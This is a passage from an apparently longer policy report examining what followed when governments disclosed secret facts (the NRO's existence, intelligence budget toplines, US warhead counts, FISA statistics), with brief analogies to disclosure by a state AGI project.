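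The Pentagon wanted similar protection for the NRO in 1992, and its lawyers drafted a bill to exempt the office from disclosing its organization and functions. Nobody introduced the bill, but the NRO later won an exemption from searching its operational files when people requested records. The exemption had limits, and outsiders could now test them in court. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that it did not cover the office's budget justification and ordered the NRO to process a researcher's request for the document.

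In May 1992, Prime Minister John Major acknowledged Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, which had existed since 1909, and named its chief, Sir Colin McColl. GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, was known to exist, but ministers avoided explaining what it did until 1983, after a court had convicted a former employee of spying for the Soviet Union. When the government banned trade unions at GCHQ in 1984, the unions sued. They lost on national security grounds, but the judges held that courts could review the kind of power the government had used.

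The Intelligence Services Act of 1994 gave MI6 and GCHQ a basis in statute. It defined their functions, required ministers to authorize certain operations, and set up a tribunal for complaints and a committee of parliamentarians to examine spending, administration and policy. There is no good public evidence on whether acknowledgment harmed MI6's operations. MI6's existence had been kept secret mainly from the British public. Moscow can't have learned much from the admission, since Kim Philby, a Soviet agent, had been a senior MI6 officer in the 1940s.

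### What Congress knew about the NRO's headquarters

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) acknowledged its existence in 1992 but not the headquarters it was building in Chantilly, Virginia. A subsidiary of the defense contractor Rockwell had bought the 68-acre site in 1990 to hide the real owner. The project stayed classified until August 8, 1994, when President Clinton declassified it at the urging of senators. Two days later, the Senate intelligence committee held the first public hearing in the NRO's history.

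Congress had some information about the $310 million building that newspapers said a spy agency had hidden from it. The 1990 appropriations act included $30 million for facilities, and that February the CIA director and the defense secretary sent the committee's chairman plans to seek more than $195 million, according to The Virginian-Pilot. In the debate on the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1995* (1994), a senator conceded that the committee had also known the building's size. The NRO's budget request for 1993 had mentioned 800,000 square feet, and the next year's, four buildings with about a million. Moreno (2015) notes in *Westfields*, the NRO's own history of the dispute, that Faga had written 22 letters to the congressional committees about the project.

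The Senate committee lacked a reliable total for the cost of the NRO's headquarters. The NRO had put the money in its "base" budget, which was meant for maintaining existing capabilities, and never presented the building as a separate project. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *NRO Headquarters Project* (1995), the transcript of the hearing, shows how misleading the partial figures were. In November 1992 officials gave the committee's staff a cost of $175 per square foot, excluding taxes, utilities, furniture and supplies. For 1.06 million square feet, that comes to about $186 million. When the committee's auditors asked for the whole budget in 1994, the NRO reported $347 million. Senator Howard Metzenbaum said the office had struggled to produce even that figure because it had never budgeted for the building separately.

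The two intelligence committees disagreed about whom to blame. Dan Glickman, who chaired the House committee, found no attempt to hide the project. A joint Pentagon and CIA review concluded in November 1994 that the NRO had broken budgeting guidelines but had not meant to mislead Congress. The reviewers came from the NRO's two parent organizations, so their finding on intent deserves some caution, but Glickman had reached the same view independently. The senators admitted that they should have asked more questions.

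The dispute is almost the reverse of mosaic inference, because cleared overseers had most of the information for years and did not put it together. They would have learned more about the cost from one published total than they did from the 22 letters.

In *Get Smarter*, the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned against excessive secrecy, called the affair a "textbook example" of needless secrecy blocking oversight. The joint review partly supports this. It found the construction cost reasonable for the building's size, but also found room for another 500 to 1,000 people. It concluded that if the project had been openly governmental, it might have received an independent check and ended up smaller. Still, the committee could have demanded a total in closed session at any time.

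Publicity led senators to propose, within days, capping the project at $310 million in the U.S. Senate's *DeConcini (and Others) Amendment No. 2557* (1994). The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the committee's questions also led to the discovery of unspent NRO money, which one Senate aide called a "pot of gold". The CIA's new director ordered the office's finances restructured.

### Did the feared harms appear?

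The best evidence on whether such an admission causes diplomatic trouble comes from an earlier case. On October 1, 1978, President Carter acknowledged that the United States photographed other countries from space, hoping to convince Americans that their government could detect Soviet cheating on an arms treaty. *Declassifying the “Fact of” Satellite Reconnaissance* (Richelson, 2007) reports that the State Department reviewed the reactions two weeks later and found that the feared consequences had not occurred. The admission also failed to reassure the public, which was still worried about the treaty according to a November memo.

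No comparable assessment of the 1992 announcement seems to be public. The latest dated memo in Richelson's collection on the announcement was written eleven days afterward, too early to show much. Foreign governments may have complained in private, but they had known about the satellites for years and had less reason to protest over the name of an office.

Helms was right that one disclosure would lead to others. The government released early satellite photographs in 1995, began acknowledging NRO launches in 1996 and named major ground stations in 2008. But it was slow to declassify the satellite programs themselves. Those Richelson lists were declassified 22 to 48 years after they ended. Officials acknowledged launches sooner because outsiders could already recognize them from the launch site and orbit. The end of the Cold War also encouraged these releases, so it is hard to say how many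 of them followed from admitting the agency's name.

The working group's prediction about audits and ordinary management came true. *Defense—Intelligence Space Integration*, a paper on the organization of military and intelligence satellites, describes how the NRO's management and oversight came to resemble the Defense Department's. The group had warned that this would cause delays and add expense. The NRO had serious delays and cost overruns with a new generation of imaging satellites in the early 2000s, but an overambitious design and poor contracting could explain them just as well.

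It is harder to tell whether foreign spies found the office an easier target after 1992, because the successful ones may never have been caught. Keeping its name secret had not protected the office very well before then. In 1978, the United States prosecuted William Kampiles, a former CIA employee who had sold Soviet intelligence the manual for one of the newest American spy satellites.

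## What does the total of a secret budget give away?

The US government admitted in 1992 that the National Reconnaissance Office existed, but it still kept secret the office's budget and the total it spent on all its intelligence agencies. Officials call a budget total published without its parts a *topline*. People argued for about thirty years over whether to publish the intelligence topline, until Congress required its publication in 2007. We can check some of each side's predictions against the figures published since then.

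### How the total became public

Congress itself had arranged the secrecy. The CIA Act of 1949 let the agency take money that Congress had nominally voted for other departments, and most intelligence spending is still part of the defense budget. *Intelligence Spending*, a 2007 Congressional Research Service paper, recounts several attempts to change this. In 1977 the Senate intelligence committee recommended, by one vote, that the government publish a total, but the full Senate never acted. The House committee held hearings the next year and unanimously decided against publication.

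CIA director George Tenet released the first official total, $26.6 billion for 1997, in October of that year, under pressure from a lawsuit by Steven Aftergood, an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Tenet released the 1998 total, $26.7 billion, the following March, but withheld the 1999 total. Aftergood sued for it and lost, because the judge deferred to Tenet's view that a third consecutive year would provide "too much trend information". Aftergood sued again for the 2002 total, but the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Spending Trends* (2024) still has no figures for 1999 to 2004.

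In 2004 the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks recommended publishing the total intelligence budget and a figure for each agency. Congress required only the total, in a 2007 law that covers the National Intelligence Program, which funds the CIA and the strategic work of other agencies. The Director of National Intelligence must publish the program's appropriation within 30 days of the end of the fiscal year on September 30, unless the president finds that this would damage national security. Since 2011 the government has also had to publish the amount it requests for the coming year. The law does not cover the Military Intelligence Program, which pays for intelligence that supports military operations. The Pentagon publishes that program's total voluntarily, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025).

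### Tenet's arguments for secrecy

In *Declaration of George J. Tenet*, a sworn statement for the 1999 case, Tenet (1998) first argued that changes in the budget request show foreign governments how the administration rates its intelligence programs. A larger request means that it considers them inadequate, a smaller one that they are more than adequate, and an unchanged one that they are just adequate. Rivals could then adjust their own efforts to frustrate American spying.

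Tenet also feared that foreign analysts would match changes in the total to particular programs. For example, if the total rose by $2 billion in a year when the trade press reported a new type of satellite, they could estimate roughly what the satellite cost. Tenet said he had released the 1998 figure partly because it was less than 0.4% above the previous one, too small a change to match to any program. He added that if the total were published, foreign spies could spend their time on something other than working it out.

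Tenet's last argument was that the total could help an analyst find where the money was hidden. The federal budget has a limited number of places to hide it, so an analyst could add up the suspicious items and check the sum against the official total. Each further year's total would provide another check. Tenet regarded the secret transfer of funds as itself an intelligence method, which the law required him to protect.

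Tenet was right that a series of totals reveals more than one total does, as a simple case shows. Suppose an analyst suspects 20 budget items, each of which is either all intelligence spending or none. There are about a million possible combinations. If their sums spread evenly over a range of $50 billion and the government rounds its total to the nearest $0.1 billion, about 2,000 combinations will match the total. If the items then change independently, a second year's total will cut the 2,000 to about four, and a third will probably leave only the right one. Real budgets are much messier, because a single item can mix intelligence with other spending and the analyst may not have suspected every item.

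Tenet (2003), in *Declaration of George J. Tenet*, repeated these arguments in the second case and raised the classification from Confidential to Secret. He warned that hostile governments could share their analysis with terrorists. He also argued that hiding the intelligence total had become more important because he had publicly told Congress in October 2002 that counterterrorism made up nearly 10% of the CIA's budget request. That argument seems weak, since an adversary would have needed the CIA's budget to turn the percentage into dollars, and the total for all the agencies doesn't reveal it.

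Other opponents of disclosure argued that releasing one total would lead to demands for its parts, although neither of these declarations makes that argument. The Congressional Research Service describes the argument this way: officials would have to explain what the number included, and political pressure would then force them to release the subtotals. This is Richard Helms's "slippery slope" argument. When Tenet released the 1997 figure, he promised only that he would release nothing beyond the total.

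### Aftergood's replies

*Declaration of Steven Aftergood* answered in May 2003 that the 2002 total could not reveal a trend, because the totals for the years before and after it were secret. The total was also out of date, since Congress was already debating the 2004 budget. These are good arguments for releasing a single old figure, but not for releasing one every year.

He then showed that the government was already publishing what Tenet said it protected. Tenet had sworn that nobody publicly identified the specific amounts of intelligence appropriations. The Department of Energy published its intelligence budget every year, with a description of what the money was for, and the army published the cost of upgrading GUARDRAIL, an airborne system for intercepting signals. The Energy Department's disclosure shows that the rule Tenet described to the court did not exist, but it proves little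 about the CIA because the department's share of intelligence spending was small.

Aftergood's best example was a vote only weeks earlier, in the middle of the Iraq war, in which Congress openly appropriated at least $1,771,180,000 for classified programs. All of Tenet's objections applied to that figure too, since it revealed how much more secret activity the government thought it needed and saved foreign analysts from having to estimate the sum. The CIA was also still withholding its budget totals for 1947 and 1948, which Aftergood called a sign of bad faith. In 2005 a court ordered the agency to release its 1963 budget, which *Court Orders CIA to Disclose 1963 Budget to FOIA Advocate* (Pacifici, 2005) describes as the first such order.

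Aftergood did not believe anyone could break the total down into its parts, because it was the sum of three budgets that were themselves sums, with thousands of components. In a later filing, published by FAS, he noted that this was the only factual claim the government disputed.

### What outsiders could work out anyway

Outsiders can estimate secret spending without an official total by subtracting the open items from a published budget. The Department of the Air Force's budget request for 2027, for example, comes to $391.1 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pass-Through and Classified Spending*. The Air Force itself would get $267.7 billion and the Space Force $71.1 billion. The remaining $52.3 billion is "pass-through" money, which goes to other organizations. The magazine reports that the department has hidden funds for secret intelligence programs this way for more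 than six decades, so one of the hiding places that Tenet wanted to protect is now well known.

Subtraction gives only a rough answer. The remainder doesn't show which agencies get the money, and subtracting open items elsewhere in the defense budget leaves a figure that combines secret weapons spending with intelligence spending. The method also misses any intelligence spending listed under an ordinary heading.

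Still, an outside estimate can come close. In 2007 an intelligence official's slides included a bar chart of contract awards without dollar figures, but the file contained the underlying numbers. FAS's *ODNI Document Suggests a Larger Intelligence Budget* used them to estimate total spending at around $60 billion. The official total for 2007, completed in 2011 when the Pentagon added its part, was $63.5 billion. A foreign intelligence service could presumably do at least as well, so Tenet's fear that disclosure would save its analysts some work is a weak reason to keep the total secret.

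### What the yearly totals have shown

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes a running table, ODNI's *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*. These are some of the figures from it, with the requests for 2026 and 2027 added:

| Fiscal year | National program ($ billion) | Military program ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 43.5 | 20.0 | 63.5 |
| 2010 | 53.1 | 27.0 | 80.1 |
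| 2013 | 49.0 | 18.6 | 67.6 |
| 2015 | 50.3 | 16.5 | 66.8 |
| 2024 | 76.5 | 29.8 | 106.3 |
| 2025 | 73.3 | 27.8 | 101.1 |
| 2026 (request) | 81.9 | 33.6 | 115.5 |
| 2027 (request) | 81.9 | 50.0 | 131.9 |

The Pentagon announced on October 30, 2026 that the military program had received $30.9 billion for fiscal year 2026, as Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026) reports. The national figure was due by the same day, but it doesn't seem to be readily available.

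Tenet's way of reading such numbers has not worked very well. In 2013, automatic spending cuts reduced the national program's budget from $52.7 billion to $49.0 billion. A foreign analyst who read the drop as a judgment on American intelligence would have been wrong.

The fall from 2024 to 2025 is also hard to interpret. The government requested $73.4 billion for the national program in 2025 and got almost exactly that, whereas in each of the three previous years Congress had given it at least $3.4 billion more than it requested. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that in 2025 the military spent a whole fiscal year under a stopgap funding law for the first time. That might explain why the total didn't rise, and some one-off spending in 2024 might explain why it fell, but the published figures aren't enough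 to confirm either explanation.

Over the longer run, the total has mostly followed the defense budget. The national program grew by 76% from 2007 to 2024, but only by about 23% after inflation. The Congressional Research Service puts intelligence at roughly 11% of defense spending. Applying that share to the defense budget gives a figure within 2% of the actual total for both 2015 and 2023, so in those years the total revealed very little that a rival couldn't have guessed. But no outsider could have known the 11% without some published totals.

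Since 2007, presidents have had the power to withhold the national total, but the figures for every year through 2025 are public. This is the best evidence against Tenet's prediction of serious damage, because presidents can read the secret damage assessments. It suggests that no president thought the harm was large, though it doesn't prove that the releases were harmless, since withholding a figure hurts a president politically.

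### The 49% increase

The request for 2027 is a much harder test, because the amount for military intelligence rose by $16.4 billion in one year, or about 49%. Tenet had defended releasing the 1998 total on the ground that it had hardly changed. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* nevertheless states that the figure does not jeopardize any classified activities. (The Pentagon adopted Department of War as a second name in 2025.)

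An outsider could reasonably infer that the Pentagon wanted a big expansion of military intelligence but did not expect the national program to grow, since the request for that program stayed at $81.9 billion. The military increase also looks too large to be a side effect of a bigger defense budget, given that the Department of the Air Force grew by about 33%.

The extra military intelligence money may be for satellites, but the budget totals can't confirm it. The Space Force's classified budget would rise from $6.6 billion to $17.3 billion in the same year, an increase about two-thirds the size of the one in military intelligence. Tenet worried about exactly this kind of matching. But the Space Force's classified money could be paying for weapons, or for intelligence work under the national program, and the two increases might be unrelated.

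Some of the increase may not be new spending. The military program excludes equipment whose main purpose isn't intelligence, such as the Reaper drone, so the Pentagon could raise the total by reclassifying a large program as intelligence. In 1994 the CIA's director, James Woolsey, called tactical intelligence a "loose amalgamation of activities that may vary from year to year". An outsider also can't tell whether Congress will agree to the increase. For 2026, Congress gave the program $2.7 billion less than the Pentagon requested.

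The total of a secret budget is a useful lead for a foreign intelligence service, which could combine it with stolen documents or satellite tracking, but it doesn't identify any individual program. A state AGI project's budget would be easier to interpret because it would pay for one program instead of the work of many agencies.

### Did one figure lead to demands for more?

Helms and the later opponents of disclosure were partly right. Within five years of the first release under the 2007 law, the government was also publishing the military total and both budget requests. Tenet had sworn in 1998 that releasing a budget request would damage national security, and Congress ended up requiring the release of such requests. Agencies also released censored versions of their detailed budget books in response to requests for records, and FAS's *Intelligence Budget Data* lists dozens of them.

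But the pressure has not led the government to publish the agency totals. Members of Congress introduced bills to require this in 2014, 2015, 2018 and 2019, and all the bills failed. ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025) again ruled out any further disclosure of classified figures. The demand for detail began before the government started publishing the overall total. In 1996, Bob Kerrey, a senior member of the Senate intelligence committee, said that the government should publish several other lines of the budget.

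A leak probably did more than the topline to encourage the bills, the first of which came the following year. In August 2013 the Washington Post published parts of the secret budget request for that year, which Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had copied. FAS's *Intelligence Agency Budgets Revealed in Washington Post* (2013) compares some of the leaked figures with what outsiders already believed. The National Security Agency's budget was $10.8 billion, close to a recent press estimate of about $10 billion. Covert action (secret operations to influence events abroad) came to about $2.6 billion, and the collection of publicly available information came to $387 million.

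The official request for that year, $52.6 billion, did not show how the government divided the money. The leak showed that about a fifth went to the National Security Agency, and that covert action received nearly seven times as much as public information. These figures show priorities much more clearly than the total does, both to citizens and to foreign spies. Even the Post thought most of the document was too sensitive to print, and withheld about 90% of it.

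### What the topline is good for

Members of Congress could already read the secret figures in the intelligence committees' offices before the 2007 law. Since then, they and anyone else can also argue in public that the total is too high. When the Pentagon requested $50 billion, The Center Square's *Military spy budget surges 49%, details secret* could immediately report the increase to taxpayers, but not what the money would buy. The published total seems to have decided few, if any, disputes over intelligence spending.

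A topline figure is also too coarse to expose most waste. The NRO's disputed headquarters cost $347 million over several years, a little over 1% of the intelligence total for 1997 alone, so nobody could have spotted it in that total. Even the combined total omits some spending, such as intelligence work that the Department of Homeland Security pays for from its own funds.

Aftergood (2010), in *Intel Budget Disclosure*, argued that publishing the request as well would let Congress fund intelligence directly instead of hiding the money in the defense budget. The government began publishing the request a few months later, but the money stayed hidden in the defense budget. In 2018 the Senate tried to move the pass-through money out of the Air Force's accounts. *Bid to Rectify the “Black Budget” Fails* (Aftergood, 2018) reported that House and Senate negotiators blocked the change. The published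 Air Force budget therefore still includes tens of billions of dollars that the Air Force will not spend.

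## What followed when the United States published its warhead count?

Unlike a budget total, a count of nuclear warheads shows what a secret program produced. The US government kept the current size of its nuclear arsenal secret from 1945 until May 3, 2010. Since then it has published the number in some years and refused to in others, under presidents of both parties.

### The argument of 1949

Senator Brien McMahon was the main author of the 1946 law that put atomic energy under civilian control. By January 1949 he chaired the congressional committee that oversaw the program, but he still did not know how many bombs the country had. "Do we possess five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs?" he asked in a Detroit speech described in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010).

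McMahon said he was undecided about publishing the number, but he spent most of the speech on reasons to do it. The military budget for 1949 was $15.6 billion, and the country might need fewer ships and bombers if the atomic stockpile was large, or more if it was small. He compared the country to a general who has to train troops without knowing how much ammunition they will get. Nichols (1949), an FBI official to whom McMahon gave a copy of the speech, wrote that the senator privately thought the country was pouring money down a rat hole.

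Telling only McMahon's committee the number would not have solved the problem. Senator Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan sat on the committee, but the state's other senator, Homer Ferguson, did not. McMahon asked whether Ferguson could properly vote on taxes and armies just because Vandenberg told him the number justified the vote.

McMahon also drew a distinction much like the one between scale facts and method secrets. He thought the most valuable secret about a weapon was its existence, which the United States had already revealed. The design was less valuable but still had to stay secret, and the number of bombs belonged in neither category. Newspapers printed how many B-36 bombers the air force was building, and nobody treated that as a leak of the bomber's design.

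He also thought the case for secrecy was strong. Production figures would help other countries estimate the money, labor and materials their own projects would need. An enemy would find a known number easier to face than an unknown one, and a small number might encourage an attack. On the other hand, a rival that underestimated the stockpile might start a war that the true figure would have deterred. Both fears are reasonable, because the effect of publication depends on whether the rival had guessed too high or too low.

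### Who can release the number

The Atomic Energy Act, codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, allows publication of facts about the military use of nuclear weapons only if the Energy Department (which inherited the role from the Atomic Energy Commission) and the Defense Department agree that it poses no "unreasonable risk to the common defense and security". If they disagree, the president decides. In practice, either department can stop a release unless the president intervenes.

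From 1992 to 1994, the Act also let the president publish stockpile data if Russia and other former Soviet republics agreed to do the same. Congress then repealed the clause.

The Energy Department spent years trying to release the number. Its chronology, *Proposed Declassification of the Number of Nuclear Warheads in the U.S. Stockpile* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2000), records that the Defense Department rejected a proposal in 1992. The two departments agreed to release the counts up to 1961, but in 1998 the Defense Department refused to add the counts for 1962 to 1964. In 2000 the Energy Department asked for all the totals, along with breakdowns by purpose, delivery system and readiness. The U.S. Department of Defense (2000) replied that it considered the existing policy still valid. That refusal was easier to defend than the one in 1998, because the breakdowns would have revealed much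 more than the totals.

### What the Pentagon released in 2010

The U.S. Department of Defense's short fact sheet *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010) put the stockpile at 5,113 warheads on September 30, 2009. That was down from 22,217 when the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, and 84% below the 1967 peak of 31,255. The fact sheet also listed the count for every year since 1962 and stated that the government had dismantled 8,748 warheads from 1994 to 2009.

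The 5,113 did not include several thousand retired warheads that were waiting for dismantlement. These were still intact, but technicians no longer maintained them. The Federation of American Scientists put the total, including retired warheads, at close to 9,600. The Pentagon also left out the types of warhead, their locations and the split between active and inactive ones. At a briefing the same day, officials declined to say how many were in Europe.

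Officials gave diplomatic reasons for the release in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Background Briefing on Declassification of U.S. Nuclear Stockpile* (2010). The release came on the opening day of a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament, and the figures showed how far the United States had cut its arsenal. The United States also wanted a later agreement with Russia that would cover warheads in storage. New START, which the two countries had just signed, limited only deployed strategic warheads, to 1,550 on each side. The officials hoped other countries would follow, and named China in particular.

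Before the release, intelligence agencies examined whether the figures could help anyone build a bomb. Officials described several rounds of questions, which ended with a "very, very high degree of confidence" that the figures could not.

The yearly table let readers put numbers on some earlier announcements. In 2004 the Bush administration had said it would cut the stockpile nearly in half by 2012, but the starting number was secret. The table showed that it had been 10,526 warheads in 2001, and that the stockpile shrank by 2,144 in the year to September 2007.

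### What the official number added

Outside analysts had already estimated the stockpile closely. In February 2009, Kristensen and Robert Norris put it at 5,200 warheads in an estimate for the Federation of American Scientists. Kristensen pointed out in *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* that this was only 87 off the official figure of 5,113 for September 2009. (Some of the federation's later articles put the gap at 13, perhaps by using a later estimate.) The official count had been 5,273 in September 2008, so if the decline was steady, the true number in February 2009 was about 5,206, only 6 more than the estimate.

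Their organization's later estimates were also close, at 154 warheads too low for 2013, 50 too high for 2020 and 40 too low for 2023. None was off by much more than 3%. But by then the analysts had earlier official counts to start from, so these estimates are weaker evidence of what outsiders can do unaided.

Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists did much worse on retired warheads. *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* explains that they estimated 1,750 in 2021 because they assumed the government was still dismantling about 300 a year. The official figure was about 2,000. Three years later the official figure was still about 2,000, but their estimate had fallen to 1,336. The government had dismantled only 69 warheads in 2023, the fewest since 1994. The analysts could project a steady policy, but they missed this unannounced slowdown.

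Official figures also let outsiders check one number against another, so a government that invented one would have to adjust the others to match. The government had said that about 2,500 retired warheads remained in September 2014. Over the next six years, the stockpile fell by 967 warheads, which joined the retired group, and technicians dismantled 1,432. That leaves 2,035, which agrees with the official figure of about 2,000 for 2020.

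Some of the figures embarrassed the government that released them. In 2016 the Obama administration disclosed that it had dismantled 109 warheads the year before, its lowest annual total so far. The Federation of American Scientists' *Updated Nuclear Stockpile Figures Declassified* quotes Kristensen's conclusion that Obama had reduced the stockpile less than any other president since the Cold War. Without the disclosure, critics could have said the same from their own estimates, but the administration could have declined to discuss them. Aftergood's main objection to keeping an open secret classified, in *Pentagon Blocks Declassification of 2018 Nuclear Stockpile* (2019), is that officials can't discuss the number in public and nobody can question them effectively about it.

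A warhead stockpile is easy to estimate because it changes slowly. Between 2017 and 2023, the American stockpile shrank by 74 warheads, about 2%. A state AGI project could multiply its compute over the same period, so outside estimates would go out of date much faster and outsiders would probably learn more from an official figure.

### Releases and refusals since 2010

The 2010 release did not commit the government to another. When the Federation of American Scientists asked for the current number some time later, the Pentagon replied that it was classified. Official fact sheets, such as the U.S. government's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2014), and the federation's accounts of its own requests supply the rest of the record:

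| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| May 2010 | Released 5,113 for September 2009, with earlier years |
| April 2014 | Released 4,804 for September 2013, with 2010 to 2012 |
| 2015 | Released 4,717 for September 2014 |
| 2016 | Released 4,571 for September 2015 |
| January 2017 | Released the count for September 2016 |
| March 2018 | Released 3,822 for September 2017 |
| April 2019 | Refused the count for September 2018 |
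| Around the end of 2020 | Refused the count for September 2020 |
| October 2021 | Released 3,750 for September 2020, with 2018 and 2019 |
| 2023 | Refused the counts for September 2021 and 2022 |
| February 2024 | Refused the count for September 2023 |
| July 2024 | Released 3,748 for September 2023, with 2021 and 2022 |

The government has published every count through 2023, though some came out about three years late. These gaps arose because the two departments do not release the number automatically. The Federation of American Scientists proposed in 2014 that they do so every year, but they refused and insisted on a separate request for each year, according to the federation's *Size of U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Remains Classified*.

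The government could therefore stop publishing the count with almost no effort. In 2019 the Energy Department did not object to releasing the 2018 figure, but the Defense Department did, and the refusal letter gave no reason. An official told Aftergood that the releases had failed to make Russia more open and that "it's not a bilateral world anymore", so the Pentagon wanted more openness from China as well. The intelligence budget total, which the law requires the government to publish, has had no such gaps since 2007.

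The Biden administration resumed publication in October 2021 and stopped again within a year. In August 2022, Secretary of State Antony Blinken told a treaty conference only the percentage by which the stockpile had shrunk since 1967, which is much vaguer than a count. The Federation of American Scientists' *While Advocating Nuclear Transparency Abroad, Biden Administration Limits It At Home* suggests that Russia's invasion of Ukraine was the reason. It also reports that in June 2023 an American ambassador presented figures from 2020 at a special session on nuclear transparency in Geneva, on the same day that the government refused to release newer ones.

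As of early December 2026, the latest published count still appears to be the one for September 2023. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates the current stockpile at about 3,700 warheads. Its estimate of 1,342 retired warheads looks low, because the government would have had to dismantle warheads at about four times the 2023 rate to reach it from 2,000.

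The United States has also stopped publishing warhead totals under New START. The last appeared in May 2023, after Russia suspended its participation. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the broader agreement that officials in 2010 had hoped for was never reached.

### Did other countries follow?

Britain came closest to matching the US disclosure. Before 2010 it had given only a maximum for warheads available for use, most recently fewer than 160. In 2010 it published a ceiling of 225 for the whole stockpile and planned to lower it to 180. RUSI's *Going Ballistic* lists the other limits Britain made public: 120 operational warheads, and no more than 40 warheads and eight missiles on each submarine.

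In March 2021 Britain raised its overall warhead ceiling to 260 and stopped publishing the other figures. *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* argued that ambiguity "complicates the calculations of potential aggressors" and makes a first strike less likely. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the secrecy of the first Trump administration gave Britain political cover. That is plausible, since the United States was withholding its own count at the time, but the review attributes the higher ceiling to growing threats.

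France said in 2008, two years before the American release, that it would have fewer than 300 warheads, so it can hardly have been copying the United States. On March 2, 2026, President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in the arsenal and announced that France would no longer give figures for it (Flatoff, *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation*, 2026). His stated aim was "to put an end to any speculation" (European Pravda, *Macron*, 2026), but the decision will more likely increase speculation. Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) gives an estimate of about 290 warheads, and analysts will now have to guess how far the number rises.

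Both countries announced that they would enlarge their arsenals and publish less about them at the same time, whereas the United States began publishing its count after cutting its stockpile by 84%. Governments seem to find it easier to publish a number that is falling. A state AGI project's compute would presumably keep growing, so this pattern is discouraging for anyone hoping for regular figures.

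Russia has never published the size of its stockpile. It did share data on its deployed strategic forces with the United States under New START, and the two countries carried out 328 inspections in total before Russia suspended its participation. Russia disclosed information when it got the same in return, but the publication of the American warhead count seems to have had no effect by itself.

China has not published a count either. In 2004 its foreign ministry said that China had the smallest arsenal of the nuclear-weapon states, which suggested fewer than 200 warheads. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 600, well above the British ceiling and the estimate for France.

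### Did publication do harm?

Two days after the 2010 release, a Washington Times (2010) editorial accused President Obama of "deliberately exposing a chink in America's defensive armor". There is no public evidence that any rival exploited the disclosure. The Federation of American Scientists argued in 2019 that neither the United States nor its allies had suffered from it, but the Federation had campaigned for the release and was not neutral.

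The government's own behavior is better evidence. The first Trump administration published a count in 2018, after the Pentagon had had eight years to watch for damage. When the administration stopped the next year, the official who spoke to Aftergood complained that Russia had not reciprocated but mentioned no harm. The Washington Times (2021) reported that the administration had stopped to protect efforts to deter nuclear-armed adversaries. That is a more serious reason, but nobody has publicly described a case in which the number weakened deterrence.

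The lack of visible harm may just mean that rivals learned very little. A year before the Pentagon published its figure, a public estimate was already within 2% of the truth. McMahon worried about a young program whose output other governments could not yet judge. A state AGI project might be in that position for its first few years, so the experience since 2010 is weak evidence that it could publish its output safely.

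## What do annual surveillance statistics tell the public?

The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* requires the Director of National Intelligence to publish counts every April of how often agencies used certain surveillance powers the year before, so officials can't skip an awkward year as they could with the warhead count. These counts are scale facts about spying. For example, one program had an estimated 349,823 foreign targets in 2025, but nobody can tell from that number whether a particular phone was targeted.

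The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) began the series voluntarily in June 2014, a year after Edward Snowden exposed several secret surveillance programs. According to Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026), one was the program now under debate, which operates under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Congress made the report mandatory in 2015 and has since expanded it twice. The thirteenth edition, ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), came out on April 1, 2026, and covers 2025.

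### What the government counts

To wiretap someone in the United States or an American abroad for intelligence purposes, the government generally needs an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works in secret. The court must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. ODNI counts both the orders and the targets.

Section 702 lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a court order for each target. Once a year the court approves the rules and some broad categories, such as terrorism, and the agencies then choose the targets themselves. They also collect whatever Americans write to those targets.

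Agency staff can search the stored messages for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant. Privacy groups and the government argue about these searches more than about anything else in the report.

National security letters are FBI demands for records such as phone bills or bank statements. They need no judge's approval and don't cover the contents of messages.

| Count | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
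|---|---|---|---|
| Probable-cause court orders | 352 | 342 | 278 |
| Targets of those orders | 759 | 602 | 606 |
| Section 702 orders | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Section 702 targets | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| FBI searches for Americans (year to November) | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| Other agencies' search terms for Americans | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
| National security letters | 11,158 | 10,854 | 8,865 |

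HSToday's *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities* gives 1,437 probable-cause orders and 129,080 Section 702 targets for 2017. By 2025, the number of orders had fallen by 81% and the number of targets had grown 2.7 times. Section 702 can't legally replace an order against someone in the United States, so we can't conclude from these trends that the agencies swapped one method for the other. ODNI attributes changes in its figures to priorities, world events, technology and the behavior of targets, but these factors are broad enough to explain almost any change.

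### How a true number can mislead

The number of Section 702 orders is not a useful measure of surveillance, because one order can cover hundreds of thousands of targets and some orders are refusals. The number tripled in two years, to three in 2025, but one of those three was a February order rejecting an application to collect intelligence on drug trafficking. The court approved an amended version in April.

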